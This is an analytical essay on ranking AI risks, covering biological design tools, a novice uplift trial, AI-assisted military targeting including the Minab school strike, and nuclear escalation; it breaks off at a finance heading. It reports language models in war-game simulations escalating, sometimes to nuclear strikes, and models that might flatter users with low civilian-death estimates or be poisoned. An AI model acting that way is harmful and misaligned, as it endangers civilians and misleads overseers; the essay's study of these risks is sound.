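Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an AI system may need expertise in only one dangerous field to contribute to a disaster. Its main example is a malicious expert with a model that is powerful in biology. The article predicts that the first society-wide harms will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere, but it concedes that loss of control depends on AGI.

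There is some evidence that a specialised system can be dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how researchers repurposed a drug-discovery model within hours to propose tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules. Making a weapon would take much more than a list of molecules, but the model needed no general intelligence to produce that list.

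Several of Transformer's other examples give weaker support for ranking specialised systems highly. The article mentions language abilities that have taken work from translators, and the excessive flattery of GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model. In both cases a narrow ability did the damage, but it belonged to a general-purpose model. Even a perfect example of a dangerous narrow system would show only that generality isn't necessary for disaster, and general systems could still be more dangerous on average.

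The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They think AI's risks arise mainly from deployment rather than development, so a more general or more intelligent model does little harm until people use it. They also reject Aguirre's premise about control. They consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea, and they expect people to remain in charge of AI as a tool.

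They describe progress in computing as a ladder of generality, on which each rung reduces the effort of getting a computer to do a new task. In games, greater generality was almost enough by itself for fast progress, and the program AlphaZero needed only hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and better data, but took more than two decades because each step had to be safe enough to try on real roads.

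Sophistication is also a poor guide to harm in their examples. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as criminal risk scores, and most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool, made by the health software company Epic to predict sepsis, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to detect diagnoses that doctors had already made.

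Narayanan and Kapoor also give a reason to be careful with figures on how many people use a system. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Use has grown since then, but the number of users is still a poor measure of how much people depend on a system.

Slow deployment offers less protection against deliberate attacks than against accidents. A criminal may need only an account or a download to start using a system, without the approval, training and budget a hospital needs before it changes its software. The evidence for slow adoption comes largely from organisations that have to answer to customers and regulators, so it is a better guide to accidents than to misuse.

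Most of these disagreements are about facts, and evidence could narrow them.

| Premise | What would test it |
|---|---|
| One general model helps with many kinds of harm | Trials in each field that compare the model with the other means available |
| General-purpose AI has greater reach | Records of who uses each system, how often and for what |
| A flaw in one model spreads to many products | Tests of many products built on the same model |
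| A system strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence would escape control | Experiments on weaker systems, as partial evidence |
| Expertise in one dangerous field is enough for disaster | Studies of what else an attacker would need |
| Harm depends more on access and deployment than on intelligence | Comparisons of the same model under different conditions of access |

The premise about control is the hardest to test, because a full test would require building the system that Aguirre wants governments to prevent. Weighing a small chance of permanently losing control against steady, smaller harms requires a value judgement.

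### More people, or worse harm

In biology, general-purpose and specialised AI seem to increase risk in different ways. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) distinguishes language models from "biological design tools", which are AI systems trained on biological data that can help design proteins or other biological agents. He argues that language models mainly increase the number of people able to cause harm, because they make existing knowledge accessible to non-experts. Design tools, in his view, mainly make the worst possible harm more severe, because sophisticated groups might use them to create pathogens more dangerous than any natural one.

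He sets out four situations, all without safeguards:

| | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Without design tools | Few people can cause large-scale harm | More people can use existing capabilities |
| With design tools | The worst possible harm increases | The worst possible harm increases, and more people can cause it |

Put in terms of risk, language models mostly raise likelihood and design tools mostly raise severity.

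Sandbrink bases his argument about access partly on past weapons programmes. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed to produce biological weapons, and he thinks gaps in its lead scientist's knowledge were one reason. The Soviet and Iraqi programmes struggled to coordinate large teams in secret, and AI agents might one day make such teams unnecessary. But much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning people learn it through practice rather than from written instructions. Sandbrink expected AI assistants to help with undocumented tricks that an expert could put into words, but to do little for manual skill.

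He thought the division between the two types might not last. Design tools could also widen access if their designs worked without laboratory testing, and language models with further training on biological data might become the most powerful design tools.

In 2023 Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) similarly described the existing studies of both types of AI as immature and found no immediate risk from the systems then available. AI has since advanced too far for the finding of no immediate risk to apply to current systems, and researchers have run better studies.

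### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether language models widen access. The study, run in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not language models. The other 77 could use both, with access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges, were turned off.

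Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together modelled a virology workflow. Nobody gave them technical instruction. The staff who assessed their results did not know which group each person was in.

The main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks. Four people in the language-model group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The language-model group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference was just short of statistical significance. The language-model group also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

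Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so access may have slightly reduced the chance of success, and it is very unlikely to have increased it tenfold.

So few people completed the core tasks that the main result is fragile. Two more completions in the language-model group would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is reasonable evidence against a dramatic effect from the models of the time, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

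Participants started with the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 generation of models, and received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last weeks of the trial. These models are all more than a year old and well behind the best models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate for frontier AI. The trial also did not test obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory or joining the steps into one project, so even the participants who succeeded did not show that they could complete such a project alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, was one of the trial's two funders and advised on its design, but had no authority over it.

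Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. This fits Sandbrink's expectation that AI assistants would do little for manual skill, and it suggests that AI may help more with work done on a computer. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, in which novices with language models were roughly four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They conclude that AI currently helps much more with digital tasks than with physical ones, though they caution against comparing figures from such different studies. According to another analysis they cite, trials like this one are too reassuring because tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle than many people assume.

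How much a language model helps also depends on who is using it. According to Chan and colleagues, people acting alone mainly gain information and help with problems, but still lack skills and equipment. An organised group can pool its members' skills and do more with the same information. States may gain least in relative terms because they already have experts, but a small improvement could matter more in their hands. A trial with novices therefore measures only part of what language models add to the risk.

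### The index of biological tools

Researchers can't test biological design tools the way they test chatbots. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* explains that asking a tool to design a harmful virus, to see whether it can, would probably be too dangerous and expensive. Such a test could also produce new knowledge about biological weapons, which is worse than checking whether a chatbot can reproduce existing knowledge. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, recommend relying on published research and consultation instead.

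In September 2025, Toby Webster and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and the research organisation RAND assessed such tools in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*. They identified more than 1,100 tools across 76 countries, though later accounts differ on the exact total. Zakaria, one of the index's authors, gives 1,131 in a 2026 presentation, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, while Chan and colleagues give 1,107.

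RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* assesses 57 leading tools in detail, selected from a search of eight categories, including protein engineering and vaccine design. It gives each tool a composite score based on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability. It rates 13 tools red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning they need case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 required no immediate action.

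The red tools made up 23% of the 57, but only a little over 1% of all the tools the team found. Since the team chose the 57 from the most advanced tools, the proportion of red ratings is probably far lower among the rest, though nobody has scored them. The composite also combines capability with availability, so a highly capable tool that few people can obtain might get the same colour as a less capable one that anybody can download.

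Eight of the 13 red tools, the ones that caused most concern, were fully open source. Chan and colleagues report that the analysis found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility, so developers do not seem to have restricted the more dangerous tools more tightly. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues cite another study in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

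This evidence complicates Aguirre's claim that people can govern the risks of narrower tools. His main controls work through computing power, but Zakaria notes that developers can build many biological tools with modest computing power, and that nobody can recall a tool once it is openly released. In this respect, a specialised tool may be harder to control than a much more capable language model that runs only on its developer's servers.

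There is still limited evidence that design tools have made the worst possible harm more severe. Chan and colleagues report that researchers used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the resulting viruses were viable. No published study has yet shown a new AI-designed human pathogen working in experiments. The red ratings are judgements about potential misuse based on what tools can do in legitimate research.

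The index also does not rank biological tools against language models. A red rating means high concern by the standards that Webster and colleagues applied to biological tools, while the novice trial produced a ratio of success rates, so the two results have no common scale.

### Language models that operate the tools

Most biological tools require specialist knowledge, which limits who can misuse them. If a language-model agent could run the tools for its user, that limit would matter less. The Frontier Model Forum points out in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that general-purpose AI could lower barriers in this way without advancing biology, just by reducing the expertise people need to use what already exists.

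*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), published by RAND in June, is an early test of this possibility. The researchers first checked whether agents built on seven leading language models could choose a suitable tool. They wrote 61 questions and asked each in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, an agent had to pick from 53 tools, so guessing would rarely succeed.

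Many of the seven models scored about 80% on questions that only described a function, such as designing a protein. All seven did worse on questions that described a realistic goal with some potential for harm. Refusals explain part of the drop, because the closed models, which can't be downloaded, often declined to answer. But models that answered nearly everything also did noticeably worse. The two sets contained different questions, so some of the drop may be because the second set was harder.

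The team then had the agents operate two tools that the index had marked as high priority. One predicts how viral mutations affect immunity, and the other, ESM3, designs proteins. The exercises were simplified, and one was to reproduce calculations from a published paper. The agents could often do the work, but most could not do it consistently. Many failures came from mishandled data or from errors in working without supervision. More biological detail in the instructions did not reliably help, so even a knowledgeable user might struggle to predict what instructions an agent needed.

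Lee and colleagues worked entirely on computers and did not test whether any of the protein designs would function. Their results show that agents can take the first steps with these tools. It remains unknown whether a novice could produce anything dangerous by using an agent with them. The novice trial does not answer this question because it did not examine agents connected to specialised tools.

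Such combinations already appear to be useful in legitimate science. Chan and colleagues describe a language-model system that planned gene-editing experiments, which junior researchers then carried out successfully. Those researchers had some training, unlike most of the people in the novice trial, and used a system designed for the job.

The boundary between the two types is also becoming less clear, much as Sandbrink expected. Chan and colleagues report that Claude, a general-purpose model, has designed new proteins, and that experiments confirmed these bind to their chosen targets. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a model built for proteins, belongs in the EU's strictest class of general-purpose models. A ranking could therefore list ESM3 as a high-priority specialised tool, a general-purpose model, or both.

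### What the combination does to a ranking

A ranking that scores language models and biological tools separately can miss most of the risk they pose together. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people in the world have the skills to carry out a biological attack, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year, and an attack would kill 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 100 × 0.0001 × 1,000 = 10 a year. Now suppose a language model raises the number of capable people to 1,000, and a design tool raises the deaths from each attack to 10,000. If the other figures stay the same, either system alone would raise expected deaths to 100 a year, while both together would raise them to 1,000.

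| What is available | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Language model only | 100 |
| Design tool only | 100 |
| Both, but only the original 100 people can use the design tool | 190 |
| Both, and the language model lets all 1,000 people use the design tool | 1,000 |

Scored separately, the language model and the design tool each add 90 deaths a year. Adding those scores gives 180 extra deaths a year from having both, which is correct if the design tool still requires an expert. If the language model can operate the tool for anyone, the total is 990, and 810 of those deaths result from the combination.

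There is no neutral way to divide those 810 deaths between the two systems. Removing either one would reduce expected deaths from 1,000 to 100, so an analyst could reasonably attribute 900 deaths to the language model and another 900 to the design tool, although together they add only 990. An analyst who instead counted the deaths each system would add by itself would attribute 90 to each. A trading algorithm that caused harm equivalent to 500 deaths would rank below both systems by the first method and above both by the second.

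The real effects are unlikely to be so symmetrical. The novice trial suggests that mid-2025 language models did not increase the number of people with the necessary laboratory skills anywhere near tenfold. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how much design tools have raised the worst possible harm. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the real case falls between the last two rows, since agents could sometimes operate specialised tools, but not reliably.

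An attack also requires physical production. Harvard's Belfer Center attributes the risk to the combination of AI models, biological datasets and biotechnology manufacturing, each of which is useful by itself. Sandbrink likewise proposed mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, because a design can't hurt anyone until it is physically made. If screening stopped nine attacks in ten, every figure in the table would fall by 90% without any change to the AI, and the order would stay the same.

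Definitions can affect the ranking too. Under Bengio's rule, a language-model agent counts as general-purpose even when a specialised tool does the biological work. In a ranking with one row for each type, the whole risk of the combination would then count towards general-purpose AI, so general systems would appear more dangerous partly because of the specialised tools they could operate.

Ranking particular combinations would avoid this, with separate entries for a language model alone, a design tool used by experts, and an agent with access to the tool. But the seven models that RAND tested and the 57 tools in the index would make 399 pairs, before counting different safeguards or kinds of user. Including only the 13 tools with red ratings would leave a more manageable 91 pairs to test, but it would miss any amber tool that became much more dangerous once an agent could run it.

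## How do military systems compare with general-purpose models?

Armed forces already connect language models to specialised tools, a combination that biosecurity researchers have only begun to test. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American staff used a platform that combined a language model with older kinds of AI to help choose targets. Most military AI is simpler, and its different types need to be separated before any can be compared with general-purpose models.

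| Type | Who can stop it | How fast it acts | Worst plausible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Its operator, if it has a remote shutdown and the link still works | Seconds from detection to attack | The same fault in many weapons kills large numbers of civilians |
| Target recognition | Whoever checks a match before acting on it | Seconds or less per image | Forces attack civilians whom the software labelled as soldiers |
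| Decision support | Analysts, lawyers and the commander who approves a strike | Minutes from data to a list of targets | Many mistaken strikes in one campaign, or advice that leads a government to escalate |
| Nuclear early warning and command | Duty officers, then the national leadership | Minutes from warning to decision | Nuclear war |
| Logistics | Staff, at almost any point | Hours to weeks | Units run out of ammunition or fly unsafe aircraft |

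The times are approximate. Nuclear command ranks first by worst possible outcome and logistics ranks last, but the three types in between are hard to order because they often work in sequence. For example, recognition software labels a building, decision-support software adds it to a target list, and a weapon hits it.

The risk from a single military system can also vary widely from day to day, depending on conditions. Air Force Times cites 2024 Pentagon data in which Maven, the main American targeting platform, identified objects with roughly 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are too old to describe the current software.

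Nuclear uses of AI also differ in risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* treats software that models ageing warheads as a lower operational risk than AI in early warning, where officers have to make grave judgements quickly. Early-warning sensors already use simple forms of AI, and better versions might reduce the danger by giving leaders more time. Under American policy, set out in a 2025 defence act, AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This requirement keeps a person in the process but does not ensure that the person has accurate information.

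### A hierarchy with weapons at the top

*A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems*, which the law blog Opinio Juris published in 2024, proposed five levels of risk. Jack Shanahan, the retired US Air Force general who wrote it, was the first director of Project Maven, the programme that produced the platform. The Indian general R.S. Panwar devised the original version of the framework, and officers, diplomats and lawyers from several countries refined it in unofficial talks. Shanahan had found no formal risk scheme for military AI anywhere, and the EU's risk classes, which exclude military AI, were only a starting point.

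| Level | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons posing excessive risk, which most states think nobody should use or even develop | AI that replaces human judgement in authorising a nuclear launch |
| 2 | Permitted weapons, high risk | A self-contained, fully autonomous lethal weapon |
| 3 | Permitted weapons, medium risk | A purely defensive autonomous system |
| 4 | Critical decision support, directly connected to fighting | A generative model that plans attacks |
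| 5 | Non-critical decision support | Personnel or finance software |

An assessor first decides whether a system is a weapon or decision support. Weapons then go into one of the top three levels according to how predictable, reliable, explainable and unbiased they are, and according to six further criteria:

- whether the weapon is self-contained, part of a network or part of a swarm
- whether it is lethal
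- how autonomous it is, and whether it keeps learning in use
- whether its purpose is mainly offensive or defensive
- whether its effects are reversible
- whether it is nuclear

Shanahan gives no weights. He also wants assessors to consider context, including urgency and the consequences of not using the system. He knew of no Level 1 system in service or under development.

The hierarchy gives reversibility more weight than most civilian schemes do, but its first question largely determines the ranking. Software that helps choose a thousand targets can't rise above Level 4, while a gun that automatically shoots down missiles approaching a ship would normally be in Level 3. Shanahan wants thorough testing for both, though he says that tolerance of risk might be higher for critical decision support than for weapons that use physical force. The comparison leaves out exposure, even though the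 targeting software may affect people across a whole country, while the gun endangers whatever is near one ship.

A general-purpose model's level depends on its use. The same language model belongs in Level 5 when it drafts personnel letters and in Level 4 when it plans attacks. Logistics software is also hard to classify, because Level 5 excludes anything integrated into support for fighting, and software that sends ammunition to the front supports fighting.

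### A method for assessing one weapon at a time

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, start from a particular weapon and the place where an army will use it. They adapt a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in which four factors determine the size of a risk. Hazard covers the weapon's properties, including its autonomy, explosive payload and range. Exposure covers the people and things that could be harmed, including civilians and power stations. Vulnerability covers what makes them easier to harm, and response covers what reduces the harm, such as a remote shutdown or a limit on where the weapon can fly.

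When a drone carries cluster munitions over a town, its payload raises the hazard and the residents are exposed. Those who can't leave because of disability or poverty are more vulnerable. A geofence that keeps the drone out of the town centre improves the response. These factors can also trigger one another, as when a malfunction causes a chain of unintended attacks.

Assessors then place the weapon on a matrix with five levels of severity and five bands of likelihood. Blanchard and colleagues offer the matrix as an illustration and acknowledge Cox's criticisms of such tables. Those criticisms are fairly strong here, because the matrix rates major harm that is up to 20% likely as "low" and light harm that is 60 to 80% likely as "high".

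Their most useful addition is a correction for weak evidence. If assessors put the chance of an error below 20% but know little about the weapon, they can rate the error as if it were in the next probability band up and supported by strong evidence. For serious harm, this would change the rating from negligible to high. An army would therefore find it harder to call a barely tested weapon safe.

The last stage is to decide how much risk is acceptable. Blanchard and colleagues borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

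W = (I_x × W_x) / (C_y × W_y).

I_x is how badly the weapon interferes with a principle, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, and C_y is how important it is in the circumstances to satisfy a competing interest, such as national security. W_x and W_y are how much the community values the principle and the interest in general. A higher result favours protecting the principle. If W_x and W_y are equal, the interference scores 4 and the military need scores 2, the result is 2. If the war goes badly and the need rises to 8, the result falls to 0.5, so using the same drone over the same town becomes more acceptable.

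Blanchard and colleagues decline to assign numbers themselves, because people could reasonably see them as arbitrary. They want an international forum to settle how much risk is tolerable, but concede that it is hard to say who belongs to the community concerned. Their method would help a government decide about one weapon, but it does not rank weapons against language models. Their definition of an autonomous weapon also excludes software that recommends a target to a person.

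### Has concern about mass-casualty weapons hidden the greater danger?

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that policymakers have concentrated on the wrong military risk. Debate about general-purpose models has centred on whether they could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while armies have been using AI for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets, where mistakes have already killed civilians. The paper's main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, three systems that Israel used in Gaza.

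Khlaaf and colleagues argue that rules aimed at mass-casualty weapons rely on restricting the release of a model's weights, or parameters, and on compute thresholds, which a small military model can escape. They add that commercial models learn from personal data, which has intelligence value, and that attackers can sometimes extract training data by querying a model. They conclude that governments may need to keep military systems and personal data entirely separate from commercial models.

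The best reply is that an engineered pandemic could kill millions, far more than any known targeting error, so governments can sensibly spend a great deal on this danger even though it hasn't yet materialised. The evidence from Gaza is also a weaker case against general-purpose models than it first appears, because Khlaaf and colleagues say that the three Israeli systems are not such models and present them as a precedent.

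Events have since supported part of the warning from Khlaaf and colleagues, as American forces used language models in targeting in Iran less than two years later. It is less clear that personal data in those models' training made any difference, because the reported uses include more mundane work such as summarising documents. Khlaaf and colleagues make a strong case that targeting systems deserve more attention than they were getting. Whether those systems are more dangerous than models that could help with a biological attack is again partly a value judgement.

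### Is decision support neglected?

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, object to the assumption behind Shanahan's ranking. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It requires senior leaders to review autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It does not cover software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think such software has escaped scrutiny because people assume that a human who gives the final approval has exercised judgement. By the time of that approval, the software has already selected the options, attached confidence levels and estimated the civilian harm.

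Rosen and Anderson-Samways list ways in which a system built on an advanced general-purpose model might mislead its user. An enemy could corrupt the model's training data or feed it false sensor readings. The model might learn to favour targets that are easy to confirm over those that matter, or give low estimates of civilian deaths because its users prefer them. Researchers have observed these failures in experiments with leading models, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways say only that the failures could plausibly occur in military use. Some of the human failings they describe long predate these models, such as people trusting automated advice too readily and losing skills they stop practising.

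In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey extend the complaint to AI companies, whose public "red lines" concern extreme cases such as weapons with no human involvement. They think these promises divert attention from the targeting tools the same companies help to build. Companies mostly test their models in calm, static conditions, and these tests reveal little about how an exhausted officer will respond to the model's output during a war.

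Speed is the strongest part of the case. Shoker and Dorsey report that the United States credited AI systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran, and that some Israeli soldiers reportedly had 20 seconds to validate a target in Gaza. If a careful review takes half an hour, reviewing 1,000 targets a day takes 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve them all in under six hours, and there would still be a human in the loop.

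Supporters of the usual order can reply that even a hurried human can refuse. Once an army has launched a fully autonomous weapon, there may be nobody able to notice that the target is a school. Decision support can also prevent deaths by finding information that people miss. The Pentagon says it has added a layer of data about civilians to Maven, and that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate such information by 97% in an exercise. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified this, and that faster validation isn't necessarily accurate.

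For a single decision, an autonomous weapon is probably more dangerous than software that recommends a target to an officer who has time to examine it. Over a campaign, if officers approve almost everything, the human check adds little, and the much larger number of targets the software recommends may matter more than the difference in autonomy.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. In November, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gave a toll of 156, including 120 children. Several news organisations have cited American officials confirming US involvement, but the Associated Press (2026) found in July that the administration had not directly accepted blame.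 The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

The Minab school site had once belonged to a military compound. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that satellite images showed new walls, a separate entrance and a playground, but American databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets.

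Accounts of AI's part in the strike have changed over time. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the compound was probably on a list that human analysts had compiled over decades, and that other people would have reviewed it a day or two before the attack. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make the error, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

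Chennamkulath recounts a September Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. Officials familiar with the inquiry described outdated intelligence and a wrong classification, but also compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision.

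These accounts are more compatible than they look. People may have left a false record in a database, software may have turned it into a recommendation, and an officer with little time may have approved it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes roughly this view, describing AI as amplifying existing failures. But unnamed officials supplied the details of the software's role, and the published findings could contradict them.

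Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's Claude was reportedly part of the platform at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*). Even if both statements are true, accurate software could have passed on a false record. A company may also be unable to see how a military customer uses its model.

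Writers at Lawfare blame the Pentagon's flawed process for selecting targets, not the use of AI in it. This is the most persuasive answer to anyone who cites Minab as proof that decision support is dangerous, because armies bombed the wrong buildings long before they had AI. But Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it simply copies existing military tasks. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

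### Where Maven belongs in a ranking

Maven began in 2017 as computer vision for sorting drone footage, so it was clearly a specialised system. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it now combines radar, satellite images, intercepted communications and other data, and suggests which unit should attack a target and with what weapons. Developers merged Claude into Maven in late 2024. Klare says the combined system can list targets and rank them by importance, while Albergotti says Claude quickly scans and summarises documents. Shoker and Dorsey say that American forces used language models to identify and prioritise targets in Iran. Maven was mainly a specialised platform with a general-purpose component if Claude only summarised documents, but the general model was close to the centre of the system if it ranked targets.

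The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists both Maven and Claude as allegedly implicated in the Minab strike. That is reasonable for a catalogue, but anyone ranking the two by risk would have to decide how many of the deaths to attribute to each. The same problem arises when a language model operates a biological design tool.

Comparing strikes with and without the software also can't isolate Claude's contribution to the harm. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits the platform with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. Suppose 1% of strikes were mistaken both before and after. Mistaken strikes would rise from one a day to ten with no loss of accuracy. But the tenfold increase is attributed to the whole platform, so it can't show how many of the nine extra mistakes were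 due to Claude. At Minab, the software may have made no difference if the school was already on a human-made list and the United States would have attacked it anyway.

Maven's level in Shanahan's hierarchy is also uncertain. It looks like a Level 4 system because it supports decisions, but Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that parts of the software behind it can be automated to the point where a person approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. An assessor could reasonably treat that arrangement as part of a weapon and move it up a level or two.

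Maven's general-purpose component can also change. Klare reports that the United States has barred Anthropic from supplying the military because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and that the Pentagon has turned to OpenAI and others. A ranking would therefore have to state which version of Maven it covers, as well as how that version is used.

### How conventional AI could lead to nuclear war

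Military AI could contribute to worse outcomes than deaths from mistaken strikes. Writing in 2025 for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer described two ways that AI with no part in nuclear weapons systems could make nuclear war more likely.

One risk of military AI comes from decision-support software, which can push leaders towards escalation whether it organises information, predicts events or recommends actions. A summary may make an ambiguous troop movement look like preparation for an attack. Predictions of a missile's path are fairly trustworthy, but predictions of an enemy's intentions are much less so. Faster analysis may also encourage leaders to decide faster. Chernavskikh and Palayer recall the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who chose not to report an apparent nuclear attack that turned out to be a false alarm, and they doubt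 that present AI can question a warning as he did.

The other route is through autonomous conventional weapons that could destroy nuclear forces. If better sensors and autonomous drones help one state find another's mobile missile launchers, the second state may fear losing its ability to retaliate. In a crisis, it would have a reason to use its nuclear weapons before it lost them. This is true even if the first state isn't planning an attack, as long as its rival believes it could carry one out.

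Using the same equipment for nuclear and conventional warfare makes misunderstandings more likely. American early-warning satellites detect both kinds of attack, so a cyberattack on them meant to hinder a conventional war could look like the start of a nuclear one.

How much a military AI system adds to nuclear risk depends on the countries involved. Russia and the United States can launch within minutes of a warning, which leaves little time to discover that a system was wrong. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. Large, varied arsenals will probably survive a surprise attack for the foreseeable future, while those of India, Pakistan and North Korea are more vulnerable. A reconnaissance drone that poses a modest risk on one border could therefore pose a grave one on another.

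Chernavskikh and Palayer describe mechanisms but don't estimate how likely any of them is. The war in Ukraine provides a little evidence in both directions. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine explicitly includes drones among the aerial attacks that might justify a nuclear response, but Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons.

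### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested the first route more directly by giving language models the role of national leaders. The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. In each simulation, a single language model played eight fictional nations, choosing each nation's actions every turn from a fixed list that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. All five models tested escalated to some degree, and in rare cases a model launched a nuclear attack.

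SIPRI describes the models as often more escalatory than human participants. But models played every nation in these simulations, so a comparison with people needs other evidence. The models are also long out of date. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research on frontier models in simulated nuclear crises that found a pronounced bias towards escalation when time was short. This is worrying because time pressure is what makes leaders want help from software.

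The reasons for the escalation remain uncertain. Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest biased training data, or the absence of the moral restraint that makes people reluctant to use nuclear weapons. A model may also treat the exercise as a game or as fiction, and escalate because a crisis that ends quietly makes a poor story. An instruction to win, or a list of actions with few ways to back down, could also produce escalation that reflects the experiment's design more than the model's tendencies.

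Even if a model escalated in every simulation, we could not infer how often a government using it would go to war. No nuclear-armed state has announced plans to let a language model make that decision, and just over half have explicitly said they intend to keep it under human control. Officials might reject aggressive advice, or ask for several options and choose the mildest. They might also accept a bad recommendation because it arrived quickly and sounded confident. Experiments in which models play all the leaders can't distinguish between these cases. A more informative experiment would give officials the same crisis with and without a model's advice, vary the time they had to decide, and measure how much the advice changed their choices.

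## How do trading and credit systems compare with general-purpose models?

Trading firms have let software place orders without human approval for decades, because nobody could approve thousands of orders a second, whereas armed forces usually still have a person approve each strike. Finance therefore has a longer record of autonomous systems going wrong, although the best-known cases involved little or no machine learning.

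### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

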